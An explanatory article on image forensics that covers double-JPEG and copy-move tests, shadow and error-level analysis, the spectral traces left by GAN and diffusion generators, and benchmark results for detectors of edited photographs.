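Suppose the camera saved a photograph with a step of 7 for one of the 64 patterns. In that file every amount of the pattern is a multiple of 7. Someone opens the file, pastes in a figure and saves the picture with a finer step of 3. The program divides each amount by 3 and rounds, so 7 becomes 2, 14 becomes 5, 21 becomes 7, 28 becomes 9, 35 becomes 12 and 42 becomes 14. A histogram of how many blocks have each value is therefore empty at 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11 and 13, and the gaps repeat every seven bins.

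The pasted figure does not show these gaps if it came from an uncompressed picture or if the editor resized it. An amount of 10 in the figure becomes 3.33 and goes into bin 3, where no background block can fall. In the background, the first save would have turned the same 10 into 7, and the second would have put it in bin 2. *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (2018) describes how the histogram after a single save has no gaps and its counts fall smoothly on either side of zero.

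Bianchi and Piva (2012), in *Image Forgery Localization via Block-Grained Analysis of JPEG Artifacts*, use this difference to score every block. In the example, three of every seven bins hold all the background blocks, so each holds about 7/3 as many as it would after a single save. A value in one of these filled bins therefore multiplies the odds that the block went through both saves by 7/3, while a value in an empty bin cuts the odds to almost nothing. If five patterns in a block all have values in filled bins other than bin 0, which is less informative, the odds rise by a factor of about 69. A block that had been through only the last save would have all five values in those bins by chance about 1.4 percent of the time. In a real file each pattern has its own steps, so the factors differ, and the calculation assumes that the patterns are independent.

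In real files, rounding also blurs the gaps slightly. When a program opens a JPEG, it turns the amounts back into pixels and rounds those to whole numbers between 0 and 255. An amount of exactly 14 may therefore be 13.4 at the next save and go into bin 4 instead of bin 5. Bianchi and Piva assume this error follows a bell curve and measure its width from the picture. Simple rounding of a greyscale picture gives a typical error of about 0.3. At that size, a few percent of the values next to the gaps would fall into bins 3, 4, 10 and 11, while bins 1, 6, 8 and 13 would stay practically empty.

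The first step, 7 in the example, is not in the file, so the method tries each possible value and keeps the one that fits best. This works well if the second save is finer than the first. If the steps come in the opposite order, 3 and then 7, every bin receives two or three multiples of 3, which leaves a weak ripple but no gaps. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) also notes that a coarser second save easily conceals the evidence. In Bianchi and Piva's tests, the AUC was 0.999 for quality 50 followed by quality 90, but 0.53 for the same settings reversed, hardly better than guessing. Two saves at the same quality gave about 0.5, because dividing multiples of 7 by 7 changes nothing.

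The map of scores does not show which part someone added. If a forger pastes a piece of a JPEG into a picture that had never been compressed, the pasted piece is the part that has been saved twice. An examiner therefore needs to know something about the history of both parts, or at least judge which one makes sense as an insertion. The pasted piece also keeps its own grid of 8 by 8 blocks, which lines up with the new picture's grid only one time in 64 if the piece is placed at random. Bianchi and Piva also search for such shifted grids.

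### Repeated blocks

Copy-move leaves two nearly identical areas in one picture. Comparing every block with every other would find them, but a twelve-megapixel picture has about 12 million overlapping blocks, which make some 72 trillion pairs. Jessica Fridrich and colleagues published a practical method in 2003. Their program describes each block by a short list of rounded numbers, similar to those JPEG uses, and sorts the lists in dictionary order. This puts similar blocks next to each other, so the program compares only neighbours.

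A single match is weak evidence of copying, since one piece of clear sky looks much like another. The stronger sign is many matching pairs that lie the same distance apart in the same direction. Rotating or resizing the copied patch defeats this simple test, but later programs can match rotated, enlarged or mirrored patches.

Recompression affects copy-move detection less than most pixel tests, because copy-move detection compares the visible content of the picture. It cannot detect splicing or model-generated patches, and it can flag things that repeat legitimately, such as office windows and printed letters. The usual program marks both areas without showing which is the copy, although Verdoliva describes newer ones that tell them apart by looking for signs of resizing or a bad edge.

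### Shadows and perspective

A straight line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light source. In a photograph, the lines for all the objects should cross at a single spot, which often lies outside the frame. Farid points out that this holds regardless of how far away the light is or what shape the surface under the shadows has. If the lines for three people cross above the left edge and the line for a fourth points well to the right, one sun can't have cast all four shadows.

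It is often hard to tell which point on a blurred shadow belongs to which point on the object. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid deal with this by combining constraints that each limit where the light could be. A computer then looks for a position that satisfies all of them. Finding none is evidence of tampering, while finding one shows only that the shadows are physically plausible, which a careful forger can also achieve.

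Editing can also leave errors in perspective. Lines that are parallel in the real scene, such as railway tracks, meet in the picture at a vanishing point, as American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* explains. If a pasted building's edges should run parallel to the street but meet at a different point, its perspective is wrong. Lighting can also differ between parts of an edited photo. Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008) describes a method that estimates the direction of the light on each person from the brightness of surfaces facing different ways.

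These tests use the scene rather than fine pixel detail, so they can work on a small, badly compressed copy. They need clear shadows or straight edges, and the examiner has to interpret the scene correctly. For example, a street with several lamps has several sets of shadows, a road that bends has no single vanishing point, and a wide-angle lens curves straight lines.

Judging shadows by eye is less reliable than drawing the lines. A well-known photograph shows Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy, holding a rifle in his backyard. Many observers thought the shadow under his nose looked wrong, and Farid was also suspicious at first, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Is That Photo a Fake*. Farid's three-dimensional model of the scene later showed that the sun could have cast all the shadows.

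### Error level analysis

Error level analysis, or ELA, is popular because it is simple and available on free websites. Krawetz (2007) presented it in an early paper. The program saves the picture again at a known JPEG quality, subtracts the result from the picture and brightens the difference. *Error Level Analysis* (Milardo, 2012) describes a version in which white marks the places that changed most and black those that did not. JPEG compression rounds values to multiples of a step, so a multiple of 3 stays the same when it is saved again with a step of 3. Areas that have been through several similar saves should therefore change little, while a newly pasted patch should change more and look brighter.

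But the change also depends on what is in the picture. A clear sky has little fine detail to round off, while hair and printed text have a lot, so they look bright under ELA even in an unaltered photograph. Saving in an Adobe program makes strong edges brighter still, because the program sharpens them. ELA shows where the compression varies but not why. According to the *Tutorial* on FotoForensics, a site that offers ELA, a bright edge around someone's hair could mean that the head was pasted in, but it could also come from sharpening, an edit near the head or dark hair against a light background.

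The European Broadcasting Union still teaches error level analysis (ELA) to journalists. According to its *Unmasking image manipulation with EXIF data & ELA*, the error level "over the whole image should be quite even and bright". Few real photographs look like that, and a journalist who took the sentence literally would mistake the title on a book cover for an edit. Better advice, quoted by Infosec Institute, is to compare edges with edges and surfaces with surfaces, and to suspect one surface that differs from all the others. Even then, ELA misses a forgery whose parts have all been saved the same number of times.

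Uploading a picture can spoil the result. According to FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions*, Safari on a phone compresses a picture again and strips its metadata before sending it, so the site analyzes the new copy. The site does not interpret its results for users. A related method, JPEG ghosts, saves the picture at many qualities and looks for an area that changes unusually little at one of them, which suggests that the area was once saved at that quality. This is easier to interpret than a single ELA picture, but Bianchi and Piva note that it works only if the altered area had a lower quality than the rest.

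### What re-uploading does

Most pictures that fact-checkers examine have been through a social platform, which usually shrinks large uploads and compresses them again. Shrinking a picture to 90 percent blends neighbouring pixels and turns the old blocks of 8 pixels into blocks of 7.2. The new JPEG grid cuts across these blocks, so the multiples of 7 disappear from the histogram. The two-pixel pattern of the colour mosaic also disappears. Compression then leaves the same traces in the patch and the background.

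Even light processing can do this damage. Verdoliva ran several tests on forged pictures, then repeated them after saving the pictures at quality 90 or shrinking them to 90 percent. Tests that rely on JPEG traces found the forgeries at first but performed dramatically worse after this processing. Tests based on noise patterns were less affected.

The sensor fingerprint can survive resizing, but it shrinks with the picture, so the examiner has to find the right scale before comparing. Fridrich took 720 pictures from one camera, cropped them at random, shrank them to as little as half size and compressed them. Her program searched possible scales and positions and failed to match only two. The test matched whole pictures to a camera, which is easier than finding a small altered area, and all the pictures started at full resolution and high quality. A copy that has been through several messaging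 apps would be harder to match.

A screenshot records what is on the display, normally after the phone has scaled the picture to fit. It has new metadata and is often saved in a format that doesn't use JPEG rounding, so its header lists no rounding steps. If the picture was displayed at its exact size, some of the old traces remain in the pixels, and an examiner can look for them. Otherwise a screenshot damages the traces in much the same way as resizing.

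Photographing a forged picture on a screen makes the traces of editing even harder to find. The second camera adds its own fingerprint, colour interpolation and JPEG rounding across the whole frame, including the forged part. A test for missing sensor noise would correctly show that one camera took the whole picture, even though it is a picture of a screen. Sometimes the screen can be recognised by its border, a reflection or moiré, the wavy bands caused by interference between the display's grid and the sensor's. Examiners can still use shadows and vanishing points if they correct for the angle of the second camera.

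### Processing is not deception

All the pixel tests detect processing, and authentic photographs go through plenty of it. *Media Forensics* (2016) describes the examiner's task as a statistical test of whether a picture is compatible with authentic ones. Nobody knows the full range of authentic pictures, so a person still has to choose the method and interpret the result. A test might well flag the blur over the officer's face in Noem's picture of Armstrong, although the blur had nothing to do with how Armstrong looked.

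Metadata can also lead people to mistake ordinary editing for deception. FotoForensics warns that people who find the word "Photoshop" in a file often conclude that someone altered the picture to mislead, when an editor may only have cropped it. A viewer of a PBS programme once suspected that a portrait of Farid was a composite, partly because the reflections in his eyes did not match. Farid replied in PBS's *Hany Farid* that it was a single photograph with adjusted contrast and colour, and that the second light had reflected outside the coloured part of one eye.

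Adnan Hajj said he was trying to remove dust marks from his Beirut photograph. Copying a patch of sky over a speck of dust leaves repeated blocks, just as copying extra smoke over a city does. To tell the two apart, an editor has to check what the copied patch hides or adds, and whether that affects the claim in the caption.

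## Theory: how GANs and later models make a picture

A generated picture never passed through a lens or sensor, so it should lack the camera traces that help examiners find a figure pasted into a photograph. It has other traces, which come from the way a model turns random numbers into pixels. Researchers first explained these traces by studying GANs, and most later generators still contain the step that causes them.

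### Training a GAN

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which has two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator gives any picture x a score between 0 and 1, D(x), which estimates the probability that x is a real photograph from the training collection. Both networks start with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the first pictures are noise and the first scores are arbitrary.

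In each round of training, the generator makes a batch of pictures from new random numbers, without receiving any real photographs. The discriminator scores this batch and a batch of real photographs, and a program adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly so that the real photographs would score a little higher and the generated pictures a little lower. The generator then makes another batch, and the program calculates how a small change in any pixel would change the discriminator's score. It uses this calculation to adjust the generator's weights in the direction that would raise the scores.

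Goodfellow and colleagues write the whole contest as one formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average, taken over real photographs in the first term and over random inputs in the second. If real photographs score 0.9 and generated pictures score 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures score 0.6, V falls to about −1.02. Training updates the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

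For a generator that stays fixed, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data(x) is how likely x is among real photographs and p_g(x) is how likely it is among generated ones. Suppose mismatched earrings appear in 1 percent of real portraits and 4 percent of generated ones. A discriminator that could see only the earrings should score such a portrait 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. The low score pushes the generator to make fewer of them. Once their share has fallen to 1 percent, the best score is 0.5, and the earrings give no reason for further change.

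If the generated pictures matched the real ones exactly, the best discriminator would give every picture 0.5. V would then be −log 4, about −1.39, and Goodfellow and colleagues prove that no generator can get below this against the best discriminator. But the proof assumes that training can adjust the probabilities p_g directly. Goodfellow explains in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the guarantee does not apply to real training, which adjusts a network's weights instead.

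GANs had two practical problems from the start. Early in training, the discriminator easily spots the fakes, and log(1 − D) then hardly changes when its score, D, does. The 2014 paper therefore recommends training the generator to raise log D for its pictures instead, which makes the push on the generator 99 times as strong at a score of 0.01. The generator may also collapse, turning many different lists of random numbers into much the same picture, if it gets too many updates between updates of the discriminator.

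Successful GAN training shows only that one discriminator can no longer tell real pictures from generated ones. Another program that uses different features may still separate them easily.

### Enlarging a small grid

Many GANs start from a tiny grid and double its width and height until the picture is full size. Going from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024 takes eight doublings, and at each one the network has to fill the gaps between the old values. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) describes the common methods as the same two steps: inserting zeros between the values, then applying a filter that replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood.

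The trace comes from the zeros. If the brightness of a row of pixels rises and falls every eight pixels, the wave has a frequency of 1/8 cycle per pixel. Measured from mid-grey, its values are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71, 0 and 0.71. Inserting a zero after each value gives a row that begins 1, 0, 0.71, 0, 0, 0, −0.71, 0, and the wave now repeats every 16 pixels. Its frequency is 1/16 cycle per pixel, as it should be in a picture twice the size.

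But the row also drops to zero at every other pixel, which adds a second wave. The new row is exactly the sum of two waves of half strength, one at 1/16 and one at 7/16 cycle per pixel. They add up to the old values at the original pixels and cancel at the inserted zeros. The extra wave's frequency is close to 1/2 cycle per pixel, the highest that pixels can hold, at which light and dark pixels alternate. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, doubling a picture's size by inserting zeros puts a complete copy of the small picture's spectrum (the strength of each of its waves) among the fine frequencies of the large one.

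The filter is meant to remove the copy but removes only part of it. The table gives the size of the remaining copy as a share of the true wave for two simple filters. It also covers a finer wave of 3/8 cycle per pixel, which becomes 3/16 after doubling, with a copy at 5/16.

| How the gaps are filled | Wave of 1/8, copy at 7/16 | Wave of 3/8, copy at 5/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros stay | 100% | 100% |
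| Each gap copies the value beside it | 20% | 67% |
| Each gap takes the average of both neighbours | 4% | 45% |

The copy of a fine wave is hard to remove because its frequency is close to that of the true wave. A stronger filter would remove both and blur the picture. Some generators learn their filter weights in training, and nothing forces those weights to smooth the picture, so a faint checkerboard sometimes appears.

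Each later doubling halves the frequency of the existing copies. Uniform brightness has frequency 0, so the first doubling adds a copy at 1/2 cycle per pixel, and the second moves that copy to 1/4. Zhang and colleagues found bright spots at 1/4 in the spectrum of a face image from a generator with two doublings.

### Early work on GAN traces

In 2018, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues applied the method for finding camera fingerprints to GANs in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* They averaged the noise residuals of 512 pictures from one generator, which shrinks random differences between the pictures about 23-fold and keeps whatever they have in common. The average of two residuals looked like noise, but the average of 512 showed a stable, regular pattern.

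They then took fingerprints from 20 GANs and two Nikon cameras and matched each new picture to the nearest fingerprint. The matches were right 90.3 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for random guessing. Most mistakes involved two versions of a GAN that share one set of weights. Compressing the GAN pictures as JPEGs at quality 95 lowered the accuracy only to 90.1 percent, but that is very light compression, and the pictures had come straight from the generators. In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to learn such fingerprints and identify the model that had made a picture.

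To train a detector in this way, researchers needed pictures from the generator they wanted to catch, and a forger was unlikely to supply them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with AutoGAN, a network built like a GAN generator but trained to reproduce the photograph it receives. Its output looks almost the same as the photograph but contains the traces that enlargement leaves. A detector can then learn from photographs and their reproductions, without any fakes from the forger's generator.

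In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures from each of several GANs. In natural photographs, the power of a wave falls to roughly a quarter each time its frequency doubles. Power also fell with frequency in the GAN spectra, but most of them had a grid of peaks as well. For faces from StyleGAN, then a leading generator, a simple weighted sum of the pixel values correctly classified 75.78 percent of pictures as real or generated, while the same kind of sum over the spectrum classified all of them correctly.

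They also tested whether enlargement causes the peaks by training StyleGAN three times on bedroom photographs, changing only the filter that follows each doubling in size. The simple test on the spectrum was right 98 percent of the time with the crudest filter and 84 percent with the smoothest. On raw pixels, it dropped from 75 to 53 percent, close to guessing. This is good evidence that enlargement does cause the peaks, and that smoothing hides the trace from a test on pixels before it hides it from a test on frequencies.

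It was less clear whether developers could remove the trace through training. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, Durall and colleagues had proposed penalizing generators when the spectra of their images differ from those of real pictures. When Frank and colleagues tried a similar penalty, it either had no effect or made training collapse.

The last layer of a GAN mixes many internal channels into red, green and blue. McCloskey and Albright (2018), in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues*, compared this step with a camera's colour filters. The network's mixing weights can be negative, which is impossible for a filter. GANs also rescale their internal values to keep them within bounds, so their pictures have few overexposed areas, even against a white background. Counting overexposed pixels gave an AUC of 0.70 on generated pictures, but the test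 based on colour mixing reached only 0.56. Nataraj and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices*, counted how often each pair of values occurs in nearby pixels and fed the resulting 256 by 256 table for each colour to a neural network.

### Visible errors

These statistical traces have little to do with the mistakes that people look for in a suspicious picture. GAN faces were known for eyes of different colours and irregular pupils, and diffusion pictures for shadows and reflections that do not fit the scene. Hands and lettering were also often wrong. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) links the shadow errors to the generators' lack of an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene.

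A visible error survives reposting and even a screenshot, as the two men sharing a pair of legs did in the fake from Paris, but a better model may not make it. In 2018 McCloskey and Albright already expected mismatched eyes to disappear. Lettering has improved as well. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that text became cleaner when Google moved its Google Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 in November 2026. An enlargement trace, by contrast, can be present in a picture with no visible fault, and compression can remove it without changing anything a viewer would notice.

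### Diffusion models

*A Comprehensive Review on Noise Control of Diffusion Model* (2025) describes diffusion as the most prominent approach to making images. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a photograph and has a network predict the noise, without the competing networks used in a GAN. In the usual version, each noisy value is √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times the noise, where a runs from almost 1 (nearly clean) to almost 0 (nearly pure noise).

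Suppose a is 0.64, the original pixel value is 0.5 and the noise is 1. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts a noise of 0.9, the implied original is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.575, which is slightly too bright. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between predicted and actual noise over a huge number of photographs and noise levels.

To make a picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains. At each step, the network also receives a text description, converted into numbers, which guides the result. Corvi and colleagues note that training is more stable than with GANs because there is no second network to keep in balance with the first, and that the pictures cover more of the variety in the training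 collection.

Running all these steps on millions of pixel values is slow, so models such as Stable Diffusion work on a version compressed by an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one shrinks pictures and the other restores them. In the early versions of Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 with four numbers at each point, which is 48 times fewer values. Diffusion takes place on that grid, and the autoencoder's second network, the decoder, then enlarges the result eightfold in each direction. GAN training is still used here, since developers often train the autoencoder partly against a discriminator.

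A diffusion model starts from noise at the full size of its grid, so it lacks the GAN's long chain of doublings from a tiny grid. The decoder still enlarges the grid, though, and leaves the predicted trace. Corvi and colleagues compared three similar models. Two had decoders that enlarge fourfold, and their spectra peaked at multiples of 1/4 cycle per pixel. The third model's decoder enlarges eightfold, and its spectrum peaked at multiples of 1/8. Some other generators they studied had much weaker peaks, but none was free of traces in 2023.

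Diffusion models also get the balance of coarse and fine detail slightly wrong. Corvi and colleagues found differences from real photographs at middle and high frequencies, especially along diagonals, and *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports traces at low frequencies too. These coarser, low-frequency traces may be more useful for detection, because JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail.

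The autoencoder leaves another trace. A picture that has already been through it changes very little on a second pass, much as a JPEG value that is already a multiple of 3 stays the same when saved again with a step of 3. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows that detection depends closely on having the exact decoder. Tests with the right decoder detected 94 to 100 percent of its generator's pictures, with false alarms on 5 percent of real ones, while tests with nearly identical versions detected 7 to 42 percent. This method can therefore work well for a known open model but is of little use for one whose decoder is private.

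A model can also learn traces from its training pictures. Corvi and colleagues found the 8-pixel grid of JPEG blocks in pictures that came straight from two diffusion models. The training photographs, all of bedrooms, had been saved as JPEGs at quality 75, and the models had reproduced the grid. An examiner would therefore be wrong to take the grid in these pictures as a sign of an ordinary photograph that had been compressed once.

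All this applies to files that have not been altered since they were generated. When Corvi and colleagues blurred, resized or compressed pictures from Stable Diffusion, the regular pattern usually became hard to recognise, and strong JPEG compression hid it completely.

### Generators inside chatbots

In 2026 many people make pictures by asking a chatbot. People create 4 billion images a week with ChatGPT and OpenAI's other tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026). Google's counterpart is the Nano Banana family, which is built on its general model Gemini (Google DeepMind, *Nano Banana*). Midjourney, which was used to make the picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket, is still a competitor.

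In these systems a language model reads the request, the earlier conversation and any picture the user has uploaded. OpenAI's version can also reason about the picture before drawing it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. This helps with requests that need planning, such as a poster with a consistent set of dates. It also helps forgers, because the model can work out what a street sign or uniform should look like.

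OpenAI and Google have published little about how their current models turn a plan into pixels. In the two main methods described in published research, the language model either steers a diffusion model or produces the picture as a sequence of codes, much as it produces words. DALL·E Mini, an older open model, uses the second method. Its autoencoder represents a 256-by-256-pixel picture as 256 codes from a fixed list. A transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) predicts the codes one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels. In tests by Corvi and colleagues, DALL·E Mini's pictures had periodic traces similar to those of another model with the same design.

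Any system that ends with an enlarging decoder could leave a trace of this kind. When the model is private, researchers have to measure the trace from the model's output, and they may have to start again after each release.

### AI edits to part of a photograph

Researchers call it inpainting when a model fills part of a real photograph. The result is a tampered photograph in which some pixels are generated, and the number of generated pixels depends on the tool.

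In the standard method for latent diffusion, the autoencoder compresses the whole photograph into a grid, the diffusion model replaces the marked part of that grid, and the decoder redraws the whole picture from it. The unmarked area looks the same, but all its pixels are new. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute 97 percent of the change in the unmarked area's spectrum to the autoencoder alone.

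Compressing the image removes mainly fine noise. The compressed grid is too small to store random grain, so the decoder has to guess it, and it is trained to keep the squared error small. If a pixel's noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, a guess of 0 gives the smallest squared error on average, so the decoder leaves the noise out. This also removes the camera's sensor fingerprint, in the background as well as in the edited part.

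A trace across the whole frame therefore can't show how much of a scene is invented. One detector in the study flagged 91 percent of real photographs that had only been through the autoencoder, with nothing added or removed. A newsroom that got the same result for a picture of an arrest would not know whether a model had invented the arrest or only softened a shadow.

Other tools keep the original pixels outside the marked area, so the background still has its camera noise and compression history, and only the filled patch comes from a model. In the benchmark by Nebioglu and colleagues, the median edit covered about 4 percent of the picture, or roughly half a million pixels in a twelve-megapixel photograph. Detectors that depend on a trace across the whole picture mostly miss such edits.

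The early GAN tests, too, had trouble detecting small edits. McCloskey and Albright's test, which counts overexposed pixels, had an AUC of 0.70 on wholly generated pictures but 0.61 on photographs in which only some faces came from a GAN, because the real pixels diluted the count.

A chatbot asked to change a tie in a photograph may also visibly alter a face in the background. Gangwar reports that Google's November update made such unrequested changes less likely. OpenAI advertises more precise edits in Images 2.6. As the tools improve, stray changes will reveal fewer edits. A checker who finds the original can still subtract one picture from the other. Faint differences will appear everywhere if the photograph was redrawn, but only in the edited area if the rest kept its camera pixels.

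## Laboratory tests of detectors for edited photographs

Each trace test looks for one kind of mark, so an examiner has to guess which kind a forger left. Most researchers now train neural networks on large collections of edited photographs instead. The network has to decide whether a photograph has been edited and mark the edited pixels on a map, which is called localisation. The makers of the test pictures record which pixels they changed, so they can score both answers.

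The usual score for the map is the pixel-level F1, which *OCBI* (2026), a paper on one such detector, defines as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of edited pixels that the detector marked, FP the number of untouched pixels it marked, and FN the number of edited pixels it missed. If a forger changed 400 pixels of a 10,000-pixel picture and a detector marks 500 pixels, 300 of them inside the edit, then TP is 300, FP is 200 and FN is 100. F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), is then 600/900, or 0.67. Some papers report IoU (intersection over union), which is TP / (TP + FP + FN), or 0.5 in this example.

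A detector that marked no pixels as edited would classify 96 percent of these pixels correctly but have an F1 of 0. AUC can also be misleadingly high when few pixels are edited, so *A Unified Framework for Image Manipulation Localization Under Multi-Type Weak Supervision* (2026) reports only F1. The detector in *OCBI* had an AUC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.62 on the same validation pictures.

Papers often average F1 over edited pictures only, as *OCBI* does, so a detector can wrongly mark part of every genuine photograph as edited without lowering its score.

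### The usual test sets

Four older image collections appear in many papers. The fakes in CASIA are splices and copy-moves. Detectors often train on its second version, which has 7,491 authentic and 5,123 manipulated pictures according to *Propose and Rectify* (2025). Columbia contains only splices, made by pasting part of one photograph into another without hiding the join. COVERAGE has 200 pictures and tests whether detectors can find copy-moves in scenes that already contain similar genuine objects. NIST16, from an evaluation by the US standards institute, mixes splicing, copy-move and removal. Some researchers now use a cleaned version of NIST16 because the original has label leakage, which lets a detector learn answers to test pictures during training.

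These pictures differ from news fakes mostly in ways that make detection easier. The files come more or less straight from the editing program, without years of reposting. Fakes also make up a far larger share of the test sets than of the pictures that reach a picture desk. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) uses six older sets that contain 1,530 fake and 1,412 real pictures. The makers wanted test material, so few of the edits would change anyone's view of a public event.

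### ManTra-Net and TruFor

Wu, AbdAlmageed and Natarajan (2019), in *ManTra-Net*, first trained a network to distinguish 385 kinds of image processing, so that it could describe the processing in each small area of a picture. A second part of the network then looks for areas that stand out. It finds the picture's dominant feature and treats anything sufficiently different as anomalous, according to the VIMAL laboratory's project page (*ManTra-Net*, 2019). The network therefore does not need information about the forger's method, as long as the edited area was processed differently from its surroundings.

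TruFor learns its main signal from untouched photographs. Guillaro and colleagues collected 24,757 of them, from 1,475 camera models, and processed them with up to 512 combinations of resizing, compression and changes of brightness or contrast. They trained a network to produce the same noise pattern for two patches only if the patches shared a camera model, a position in the frame and a processing history. A pasted patch should then break the pattern. A second network combines the pattern with the visible picture to map the areas that appear to have been edited. A third part estimates how far to trust each area of the map, because genuine areas with unusual statistics can also be marked as edited.

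The table gives F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on datasets that none of the detectors had trained on. It includes CAT-Net v2, a detector based on JPEG traces, for comparison.

| Test set | ManTra-Net | CAT-Net v2 | TruFor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA, first version | 0.180 | 0.752 | 0.737 |
| Columbia | 0.508 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| COVERAGE | 0.317 | 0.381 | 0.600 |
| NIST16 | 0.172 | 0.308 | 0.399 |
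| CocoGlide (objects redrawn by a diffusion model) | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.523 |
| Average of all eight sets | 0.364 | 0.601 | 0.696 |

TruFor's average rises to 0.785 if the researchers choose the best threshold for each picture, but that requires knowing the correct answer in advance. When the task was to decide whether a picture was fake at all, ManTra-Net had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fakes and on genuine pictures) of exactly 50 percent on every set, the same score as a program that gave every picture the same verdict. TruFor averaged 78 percent.

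### Newer detectors and harder tests

Scores on the old sets have kept rising. On copies of NIST16 that had been through Facebook, a detector called MPC reached an F1 of 0.429 in *CBDiff* (2025), and the system in *SDiFL* (2025) reached 0.499. TruFor scored 0.332, but on copies from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, so the comparison is only rough.

Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, tested how detectors perform when the pictures or editing tools differ from those used in training. They built a set of 530,640 images, more than half of them from photographs published by *USA Today*, *The Washington Post*, the BBC and *The Guardian*, and used eleven AI tools to replace, remove or insert objects. A detector called MMFusion had an F1 of 0.826 when trained and tested on news photographs edited with the same tools, and 0.515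 when the tools were unfamiliar. When trained on everyday photographs instead, it scored 0.709 on news photographs edited with familiar tools and 0.313 on those edited with unfamiliar ones. The last figure is probably the most relevant to a picture desk, which seldom knows what tool a forger used.

Even an F1 of 0.313 may overstate how well a detector works, because F1 depends on the size of the edit. If an edit covers 30 percent of a picture, marking every pixel as edited gives an F1 of 0.46. TruFor, trained on the everyday photographs, had an F1 of 0.441 on the news pictures, but its AUC was 0.498, no better than guessing.

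### After a social platform

Detectors trained on clean files are much less accurate on pictures that a platform has processed. *TrueFake* (2025) reports that Facebook shrank pictures wider than 720 pixels to that width, and X did the same at 1,200 pixels. On Facebook, an altered digit 20 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide would shrink to less than 4 pixels.

Guillaro and colleagues also ran TruFor on copies of two of the older sets that had been shared through Facebook or WhatsApp. On CASIA, TruFor's F1 fell only slightly, from 0.737 to 0.716 after Facebook and 0.713 after WhatsApp. On DSO-1, where forgers had added people to photographs, it fell from 0.930 to 0.685 after Facebook and 0.465 after WhatsApp. Picture size probably explains part of the difference. CASIA's pictures are 384 by 256 pixels, too small for Facebook to shrink, while those in DSO-1 are about 2,000 pixels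 wide. DSO-1 is also more similar to the fake picture of Putin at the G20, so its result is the better guide to how TruFor would perform on news pictures.

A detector that depends on JPEG traces can fail almost completely on pictures that a platform has compressed. *CBDiff* reports that CAT-Net scored 0.633 on CASIA pictures sent through Facebook but 0.139 on those sent through the messaging service WeChat. According to *CLUE* (2025), WeChat typically compresses pictures more harshly than the other three platforms that these papers test.

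*So-Fake* (2025) tests detectors on 100,000 images from social media platforms and from commercial generators not used in training the detectors. The images include genuine, locally edited and wholly generated pictures. The best system had a balanced accuracy of 72.0 percent and an intersection over union (IoU) of 47.8 percent.

### Regions filled in by AI

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, tested nine public detectors on edited photographs from three collections. They made the edits with four recent image-editing programs that follow written instructions. For each photograph, they had a program replace the same object twice, once with something that fits the scene and once with something impossible, such as a cat with an extra head. The average IoU was lower for the plausible edit in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The detectors seem to rely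 partly on things looking wrong, which is a problem for news, where forgers generally want pictures that look ordinary.

The best detector, FMAE, had an average IoU of only about 0.21 on the plausible edits. The edits covered 32 percent of the picture on average, so marking the whole of every picture would have scored about 0.32. A commercial service, TextIn, scored 0.072 on a smaller sample.

These numbers may not reflect the detectors' true skill, for two reasons. First, the reference maps came from software that estimates where the edit is, although human raters gave about nine in ten of them at least 4 out of 5. Second, editors of this kind may redraw the whole frame, in which case a detector would lose points for correctly marking the background as altered.

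Nichols and colleagues found that detectors performed almost equally well on edits people judged realistic and edits they judged unrealistic. For most detectors, the AUC differed by less than two points. But Nichols and colleagues compared edits of different photographs, while Zhuang and colleagues compared two edits of the same object, which is a cleaner test. An object can also look realistic but be absurd in its setting.

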